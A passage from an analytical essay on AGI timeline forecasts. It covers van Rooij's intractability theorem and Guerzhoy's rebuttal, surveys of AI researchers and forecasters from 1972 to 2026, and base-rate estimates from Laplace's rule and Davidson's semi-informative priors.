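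Language models make the figure harder to defend. A model that uses a trillion weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word) does about two trillion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, it does 10¹⁴ operations a second, a millionth of the lower figure for the brain. At $25 per million tokens, within the range that developers charged for leading models in 2025, an hour of continuous writing at that speed costs $4.50. Reading long documents and running several copies add to the cost, but much office work by language models already costs less than $25 an hour.

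A low price per hour doesn't always mean a low price per finished job, as Astra's expensive run on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The abilities that models still lack may also need far more computing. Even so, 16 per cent seems much too low for intellectual work. Machines have come close to human performance on many intellectual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing that the paper's estimate for the brain implies.

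Sanders's case is stronger for physical work. He pointed out that plenty of people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies hardly ever hire them. These people already have general intelligence, so the robots' bodies must be a large part of the problem. Like Brooks's record on robotics, this argument bears on HLMI more than on AGI.

### What van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove

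Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought progress would be fast but would not meet a high standard by a particular date. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, arguing that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They accepted that thinking may be a form of computation, and therefore that a human-like machine is possible in principle, but argued that building one by machine learning is intractable.

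A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. If no method can, the problem is intractable. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes almost instantly. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. Lighthill's combinatorial explosion is this second kind of growth.

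Van Rooij and her colleagues imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of how people behave in different situations and can draw as many examples as she has time for. From these she must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses a suitable behaviour in a new situation. The size of the problem, n, is the length of the longest situation description.

They made her task as easy as they could. She may use any method of learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program exists. Her program only has to beat chance by a small margin. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours would suit a situation, a program choosing at random would be right 5 per cent of the time, and hers would need to be right slightly more often. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. According to their theorem, no tractable method can do this.

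### The proof

They proved the theorem by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a collection of strings of zeros and ones, each labeled zero or one. It is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to decide which.

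The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two very different cases apart is intractable. The labels can look random even when a short program produces them, and there may be too many possible programs to try.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that works.
2. Give it the strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were people's behaviour.
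3. Run it several times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Like most results of this type, the theorem depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe the assumption is true, so relying on it is not a serious weakness.

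### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a more serious problem in the step where the strings take the place of human behaviour. He pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on arbitrary strings. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from any collection of examples that a computer can generate quickly. But she needs only a method that learns human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. Records of human chess games, for example, follow the rules of chess.

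The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Cryptography depends on patterns that are hard to learn, because a good code is easy to apply and extremely hard to work out from examples. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to work out from examples.

To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of deciding whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

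Van Rooij and her colleagues consider it important that the proof covers only examples a computer can generate quickly, and Guerzhoy cites a post on X in which van Rooij implied the same. He replied that this restriction excludes very little. For instance, it still allows patterns full of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever produce.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including the steps of a code, so their behaviour must contain patterns that a machine can't learn. Guerzhoy doubted this. People need pen and paper for long calculations, and a record that includes their working is much easier to learn from than one that gives only the answer. If the record leaves out something essential, such as a secret key, the machine will fail, but only because it lacks information the person had.

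A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images, for example, detect the same small features in every part of a picture, which helps with photographs but wouldn't help with arbitrary data. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reported that van Rooij and her colleagues had presented their result in a talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Nobody knows whether any inductive bias would make human behaviour easy enough to learn, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

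Guerzhoy (2026) later added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reasoning that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either P = NP or human beings are the result of an almost impossibly lucky accident. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks producing such creatures is intractable by any means. It is weaker against van Rooij, whose theorem is about learning from records of behaviour, which is not how evolution works. Children are a closer comparison because they learn a great deal from watching and listening to other people, though with brains that evolution has already prepared for this.

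### Existing systems, and what the theorem leaves open

The theorem's standard is so low that language models appear to have met it. A language model usually gives a sensible answer to a question, while a random string of a hundred words almost never is one. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that present systems seem human only in undemanding tests, and that however much they improve, they will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They call such systems "decoys".

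Careful tests expose mistakes that people wouldn't make, as Marcus has shown for years. But a system can make many such mistakes and still do far better than chance. Van Rooij and her colleagues might reply that the situations in these tests are too simple, and that the difficulty appears as they become more complex. The theorem doesn't show where that would happen, because it describes how the difficulty grows without setting a size at which learning becomes impractical. It therefore can't support a forecast of several decades, or of any other period.

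Even a repaired theorem would rule out only one route to AGI, a tractable method of learning human-like behaviour from examples of what people do. Engineers can also use information other than these examples. AlphaZero needed no record of how people play chess, and developers now train language models partly on problems where a computer can check the answer. A sufficiently accurate copy of a human brain would avoid the learning problem.

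Van Rooij and her colleagues also dispute a narrower claim, made by some companies, that AGI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can call it inevitable without a proven, tractable way of building it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But most forecasters don't claim that it is. Someone who gives AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2050 only has to think that researchers may find a method that works on the problems people face. Engineers often build things that work without first proving that they will.

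## Surveys of researchers, 1972 to 2026

Most of the people discussed so far published their forecasts because they held strong views. Surveys also reach researchers who would never write a paper about when AGI will arrive. Hanson asked his respondents how far their fields had come, but most people who run surveys ask directly for a date.

### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

The earliest known survey dates from 1972, the year Lighthill finished his report. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, who worked in machine intelligence or close to it, estimated when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives their answers, which add up to 101 per cent because of rounding:

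| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Years covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Up to 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Right about the first 50 years |

Anyone who thinks the language models of 2022 were already AGI would mark the last two rows differently. On the usual definition, about 59 per cent of the respondents were too optimistic. The median answer was between 20 and 50 years, so the typical respondent was wrong too, though less badly than Simon or Minsky. Some years before 2022, AI Impacts pointed out that almost three-quarters of the predictions had not yet failed, and that the median answer was long compared with those in later surveys.

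Little is known about how the survey worked. Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who replied to Lighthill, published the results, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the survey. The respondents apparently gave no probabilities, so someone who slightly favoured "more than 50 years" counts the same as someone who was certain of it.

Muehlhauser knew of no other survey on human-level AI conducted before 2005, so nobody can say how much the boom in expert systems, or the AI winter that followed, changed the average researcher's forecast.

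The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) gives the median year for a 50 per cent chance as 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, and 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. Conference attendees presumably think AGI is worth working on now, so their earlier date is unsurprising.

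### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times with nearly identical questions. It writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues (two at first, six from 2023).

The survey's main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that could do every task, will arrive. A separate question is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assume that no disaster interrupts science.

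| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent numbers are from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page for the latest edition. For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also gives a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task by 2027.

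As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, some respondents name the years in which they think the chance will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, while others give the chance by particular years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Each date in the table is the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent, rather than the middle answer.

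The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that drop were simply time passing, and the other 19 came from researchers moving their expected date from 2061 to 2042. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had found that the date moved only two years in the six years since 2016.

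AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when the survey was published, and the respondents had not seen GPT-5, let alone Astra. Since the forecast date has moved earlier in every edition, a new survey would probably give one before 2042.

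### Every task, but not every occupation

In the 2024 answers, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 56 years after they could do every task. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

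AI Impacts gives the two questions to different people, so individual respondents are not necessarily contradicting themselves. Because it assigns the questions at random, the two groups should hold similar views, and a gap of decades must come mostly from the difference between the questions. AI Impacts also tells respondents to consider what is feasible rather than what society will adopt. Laws and customers' preference for human nurses should therefore not affect the answers, though some respondents may have considered them anyway.

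Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but suspect the definitions and wording. Part of the reason is probably that "every task" is abstract, while people asked about occupations first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then try to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. If Hanson is right that thinking in the abstract hides obstacles, the later date is the more considered one. But naming the hardest job may also lead people to overestimate how long the others will take to automate.

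The gap lets an optimist say that researchers expect human-level machines in 18 years, and a sceptic cite the same survey for 74. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and proposed combining the two questions, which gave a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A straight line between those points gives about 40 per cent by 2066, when a 40-year career starting in 2026 would end.

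Adamczewski also took the median of the respondents' curves instead of their average. This changed the numbers a lot, but he had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. The headline date therefore depends partly on a statistical choice with no clear right answer.

Both questions include physical work, so a researcher who expects robots to be the last obstacle could give a late date for either and still expect AGI much sooner.

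### A panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they would do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI for this purpose as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

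- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90 per cent of colleagues, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is a much higher standard than the usual definition of AGI. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fall short if it wrote novels only as well as an average novelist. A footnote in the same article sets an even higher standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The cost limit is looser than for HLMI, and the definition doesn't require robotics.

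The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, but their median date was 2047.

News reports could easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the other 20 per cent. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives the overall chances:

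| By the end of | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s and about 60 per cent by the end of a career that starts in 2026.

The calculation is only approximate, because the median of several products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three panelists give chances of 95, 80 and 30 per cent that agreement comes before 2100, and chances of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, respectively, that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 40 per cent. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 19, 40 and 27 per cent, which have a median of 27. An exact figure would require each panelist's pair of answers.

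The question is also about when the panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, which may be later than when it does. They could take years to accept that a system qualifies, or a laboratory could have a qualifying system and not sell it.

### Have the experts been too cautious?

The institute also asked about the time horizon, a measure published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success on software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

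On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That nearly matched the experts' forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months left. For a horizon of eight hours, the experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The 2026 record had just doubled, and fewer than one and a half more doublings would take it from 3.1 hours to 8.

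In an earlier round, covered in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark scores suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd scored forecasts and found the same tendency. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but language models could do that by 2023.

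This is good evidence that experts' short-range forecasts of test scores are too low. It is weaker evidence that their AGI dates are too late, because developers can train for a test, and models improve fastest at software tasks that a computer can check. An expert could underestimate scores on every benchmark and still be right that the last few abilities will take decades. But experts who base a late date on slow progress should move it earlier when progress is faster than they expected.

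### Forecasts on Metaculus

In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, which anyone can join, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a harder standard. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

The harder question requires a single system that can pass a long conversation test with expert judges, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and guide a robot through assembling a complicated model car. The median forecast was 2031 at the end of 2024 and is now more than a year later, even though AI improved quickly in that period. The robot task may be part of the reason. Forecasters may also have expected even faster progress, or different people may have answered.

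These dates are far earlier than the researchers'. The definitions differ, and people who spend their spare time forecasting AI may take fast progress more seriously than the average researcher. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared five types of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It judged none of the groups especially reliable, and concluded that their forecasts together neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

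### Doubts about methods are not dates

Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers. Of its 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Marcus and LeCun's view that AGI needs new ideas, or at least shows the view is common.

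But the AAAI did not ask when AGI would arrive, so the result is not evidence of how long the new ideas will take. The result also depends on what counts as a current approach. A researcher could have called step-by-step reasoning a new method when OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and part of the current approach a year later.

A small poll from October 2026 asked about both methods and dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, in the Romanian press, reports the answers. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. The respondents answered as follows:

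- 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed.
- 24.3 per cent expected it within two years.
- 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9 per cent thought it could not be built.

On methods, 52.4 per cent said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 per cent thought they might be.

Of the 103 people polled, 68 thought AGI existed or would within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. Those answers add up to 122, so at least 19 people, nearly a fifth of the sample, must have given both. They thought AGI needed a breakthrough but did not expect a long wait. The poll is too small, and its recruitment method too unclear, to show what the field as a whole believes.

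### Who answers, and what they know

In 2023, 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey responded, and in 2024 one in ten did. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the 2023 survey, and would have answered it differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a fairly good answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. A low response rate is normal for a survey this large. Grace cites an analysis that would predict a response rate of about 10 per cent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Her team compared respondents with people who hadn't replied and found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 per cent as likely as average to respond. They also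 expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the forecast earlier.

Most of these checks concern how worried respondents are, not when they expect AGI. The survey also probably reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Employees of these companies know the most about unreleased systems. The companies' leaders generally expect faster progress than academics do, but they also have more to gain from saying so. Including more people from these companies would probably make the survey's date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

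Yudkowsky's objection to Schank, that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting, would still apply to a survey with a larger sample. A researcher who works on image recognition quickly learns whether a method works, but can't yet check a forecast for 2050. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or two. Their median date for AGI is only three years from the experts' date, which could be because both groups are right or because both rely on the same articles.

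The 1972 survey is the only one old enough for most of its answers to be checked, and its typical respondent expected human-level machines too soon. The recent mistaken forecasts about benchmarks predicted progress too late. These records don't show whether today's AGI forecasts are too early or too late, and Grace asks readers to treat her respondents' answers as rough estimates.

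## How the claims compare, and what past failures imply

| Who | Claim | Main reason | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | The programs of the day, and digital computers generally, will not reach general intelligence | They lack abilities such as seeing what matters in a situation | None | Right about symbolic programs, wrong about digital computers |
| Lighthill, 1973 | No general system will arrive in the twentieth century | The combinatorial explosion | 2000 | Correct, but language models undermine the reason |
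| Schank, 2008 | AI "in the traditional sense" will not arrive in his grandson's lifetime | People cannot state what they know | About the 2080s | Open |
| Hanson, 2012 | Human-level AI is at least a century away | It needs thousands of small innovations | 2112 or later | Open, though his respondents' estimates for language look too late |
| Brooks, 2018 | Progress will consist of point solutions for a long time | People mistake one good performance for general ability | Separate dates up to 2050 | Good on cars and robots, poor on software |
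| Marcus and LeCun, since 2022 | Language models alone will not reach AGI | They lack reliable reasoning and a model of the physical world | Marcus: not before 2030. LeCun: from "years" to over a decade | Open, though models have gained some of the missing abilities |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Machines have under a 1% chance of doing nearly all valuable work cheaply | Ten steps must all succeed | 2043 | Open, but some estimates look too low |
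| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Learning from data cannot feasibly produce a human-like mind | A proof of intractability | The next few decades | Open, but the proof has a serious gap |

### Where the sceptics agree and differ

Most of these sceptics warned against reading too much into an early success. Dreyfus compared doing so to climbing a tree to reach the moon, and Schank found that programs grew out of proportion when they had to handle more examples. Several also thought that everyday knowledge would be especially hard to give a machine. Bar-Hillel's example was a translation program that had no information about the size of a playpen, and LeCun's is a robot that has to predict what happens to coffee when the cup tilts.

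The warning about early success is still sound. The point about ordinary knowledge now applies mainly to knowledge people gain by handling things.

The sceptics differ in how much they rule out. Marcus and LeCun criticise a method they can examine, while van Rooij and her colleagues rule out any feasible way of learning from human behaviour, including ways nobody has invented. The older cases suggest that narrower claims are safer. Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Schank were largely right about the programs of their time. They went wrong when they extended their claims further: Bar-Hillel to every imaginable program, Dreyfus to digital computers, and Schank to any machine whose facts people had not entered.

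Experience in the field mattered less than one might expect. Dreyfus and Lighthill had never worked on AI, yet they judged its general programs more accurately than many researchers did, including the young Schank. This does not show that outsiders forecast better, because the dates in the longest forecasts by people with AI experience, such as Hanson's, have not yet arrived.

### Why denials look right until they fail

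Suppose AGI arrives in the middle of 2040, and every New Year's Day from 1956 a sceptic predicts that it won't arrive within ten years. The 75 predictions from 1956 to 2030 are correct, and the ten from 2031 to 2040 are wrong. But nobody can show that any of them is wrong until AGI arrives. At the start of 2040, about six months before it does, all 75 predictions that have come due are correct.

An optimist who predicted the opposite every year would have been wrong all 75 times. Both records would be the same if AGI were coming in 2140, so neither helps much in choosing between the two dates.

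A prediction that AGI won't arrive by a given date deserves more credit if well-informed people disagreed with it at the time. Lighthill took a real risk when he ruled out a general system before 2000, because able scientists were telling him to expect one in the 1980s. Marcus risked much less when he ruled out AGI in 2026, and he himself doubted that many people would disagree.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest judging forecasters by their predictions about milestones on the way to AGI. These can be checked sooner, and optimists and sceptics often disagree about them. Sceptics' predictions of this kind have been less accurate about software than about the physical world. Dreyfus was too pessimistic about chess, Lighthill about reading handwriting, Schank about labelling video stories and Brooks about general-purpose software. Brooks was right, however, to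 expect slow progress in household robots.

Marcus is a partial exception, since he was right that language models would keep inventing facts. These examples were also chosen in hindsight, and a full count of these people's predictions might show a better record. Still, the pattern matters for AGI, which requires intellectual work but not robots.

### The argument from past failures

Kassan, in *A.I. Gone Awry*, an article for *Skeptic* magazine in 2006, gives a plain version of the argument from past failures. After more than fifty years of work, he wrote, the field had "nothing but promises and failures", and its goal was receding like a mirage. The reasoning has four steps:

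- People who gave dates for AGI were wrong.
- The research programmes behind those dates stalled.
- Today's research has the same faults.
- AGI is therefore decades away, if it is possible at all.

The early dates were wrong, but this is less informative than it sounds, because any forecast whose date passes before AGI arrives must fail. The failure rate will still be 100 per cent on the day before AGI arrives. The failures do show that the forecasters were unreliable, which is a good reason to ignore their dates, but not to replace them with later ones.

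Kassan had better evidence that research programmes had stalled. One of his examples was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had predicted that by 1994 Cyc would hold 30 to 50 per cent of the knowledge people share and would learn more by reading, and that by 2001 it would match the breadth and depth of human knowledge. Cyc met neither target. Lenat's main co-worker, R. V. Guha, left in 1994 and said that people generally viewed the project as a failure.

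But a stalled method may recover. Kassan also dismissed neural networks, which in 2006 typically had no more than 64 inputs and perhaps a hundred connections. Large language models, which grew out of the same line of research, have hundreds of billions of connections or more.

The claim that today's research has the same faults is the weakest part of the argument, as the faults named in Kassan's article show. He gave two sentences devised by Terry Winograd. In one, a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, and in the other because "they" feared violence. The verb determines whether "they" means the group or the committee. Kassan concluded, as Bar-Hillel had with the pen, that a program would need potentially unlimited knowledge of the world to tell who is meant, which language models can usually do.

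He also argued from the size of the brain. If a programmer wrote just one line of code for each connection in the cerebral cortex, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and the chance of finishing it would be effectively zero. Kassan considered that the program might be short and the complexity might lie in its data, but he called the distinction unimportant. It turned out to be very important, because the code that trains a language model is short compared with Windows, and the training process sets the connections. He added that even with unlimited computing power, researchers wouldn't know what to do with it. That was a fair description of 2006, but over the next fifteen years they found a use for enormous amounts of computing power.

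One of his complaints still applies. Engineers cannot check a neural network against a detailed specification and repair the faulty part, as they can with ordinary software. No such specification exists, and the network's behaviour depends on so many connections that a fault rarely has one location. This helps explain why developers have struggled to stop models from inventing facts.

Even if the rest of the argument is right, it doesn't support "decades", because it contains no measure of how long the remaining work will take. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", steady work that people can schedule fairly well, and insight. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, takes insight, so nobody can say how long it will take, even though mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove. Hanson treats AGI mostly as grind, so he can at least try to calculate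 when it will arrive. Marcus and LeCun think it needs new ideas, and if so, a confident late date is as hard to defend as a confident early one.

Kassan used aviation to judge how long was too long for AI to go without success. Within fifty years of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, airlines were carrying passengers around the world and jets had broken the sound barrier. But he counted aviation's years from its first success and AI's from its first workshop. George Cayley had sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, so a skeptic in 1900 could have made the same argument against flight after a century of failure, three years before it succeeded. A different comparison would favor the skeptics, since alchemists tried for much longer to make gold from lead and never found a practical way.

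### What studies of past forecasts found

Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between them were common.

He and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. A forecast of that length makes the work seem important but is distant enough to spare the forecaster embarrassment. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. They concluded that expert forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

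That conclusion came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, and treated the entry "expert authority" as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good were among five people who appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's background:

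| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Even so, the groups seem to differ. People working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic, or become optimistic while doing it.

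Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts that had already failed resembled the rest, and suspected that newer forecasts suffered from the same biases. They may be right, but this evidence is weak because only forecasts with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012. A 1970 forecast that AI was sixty years away could not be among the failures, however poor its reasoning.

Many people also suspect that forecasters predict AGI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this the Maes-Garreau law. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested a later version of the data by comparing forecasters' ages with their predicted waits. If the law held, a 30-year-old would predict a wait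 of about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and waiting time would be strongly correlated. The correlation was -0.017, practically zero.

Forecasters may still engage in some other kind of wishful thinking. Kelly's small search suggested only that many people expect AI within their lifetimes, and a young person can believe that without expecting it to arrive near the end of their life.

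All these findings depend on whose forecasts the collection includes. Muehlhauser examined an edited version with 65 forecasts and estimated that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He counts 5, 18 and 23 forecasts from these groups and 29 from "other", which add up to 75 rather than 65, so at least one number is wrong. If "other" should be 19, the three groups make up 71 per cent, which fits his estimate.

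He found only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. He also points out that the people who assembled the collection had links to the same futurists, and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known other people. Perhaps because so little can be learned from such collections, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) instead analyses five well-known cases in detail, including Dreyfus's.

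### A base rate from seventy years of failure

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases. One way to estimate it for AGI without relying on anyone's forecast is to treat every year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI. Each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely at the start.

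The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow to work out a rule for estimating the chance of success from past results. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains this as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. Without these additions, seventy failures in seventy years would imply that AGI has no chance of arriving.

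To find the chance of AGI within *m* years, multiply the chances that each of those years fails:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance of no success. The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Over a 40-year career, that is 40/69, or 58 per cent, in 1984, after 28 failures. It falls to 43 per cent in 2008 and 36 per cent in 2026.

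The starting assumption behind these figures is absurd, because it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. If each month counts as a trial, the chance within ten years rises to 99 per cent. Both problems weaken the support that the figures, in which every year without AGI lowers the chance, seem to give to a moderate version of the argument from past failures.

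*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, kept the basic method but used a lower chance for the first year. To choose that number, Davidson looked at comparable cases. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build took a median of 75 years, though he picked only ones that succeeded. A notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He thought none of these comparisons was strong, and put the first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. His definition of AGI is demanding. The software must do virtually any intellectual task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

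If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, his usual version of the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1) for the next *m* years after *n* years without success. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

| First-year chance | AGI within 40 years of 1984 | Within 40 years of 2008 | Within 40 years of 2026 | Chance, as of 1956, of no AGI by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 58% | 43% | 36% | 1% |
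| 1 in 100 | 24% | 21% | 19% | 59% |
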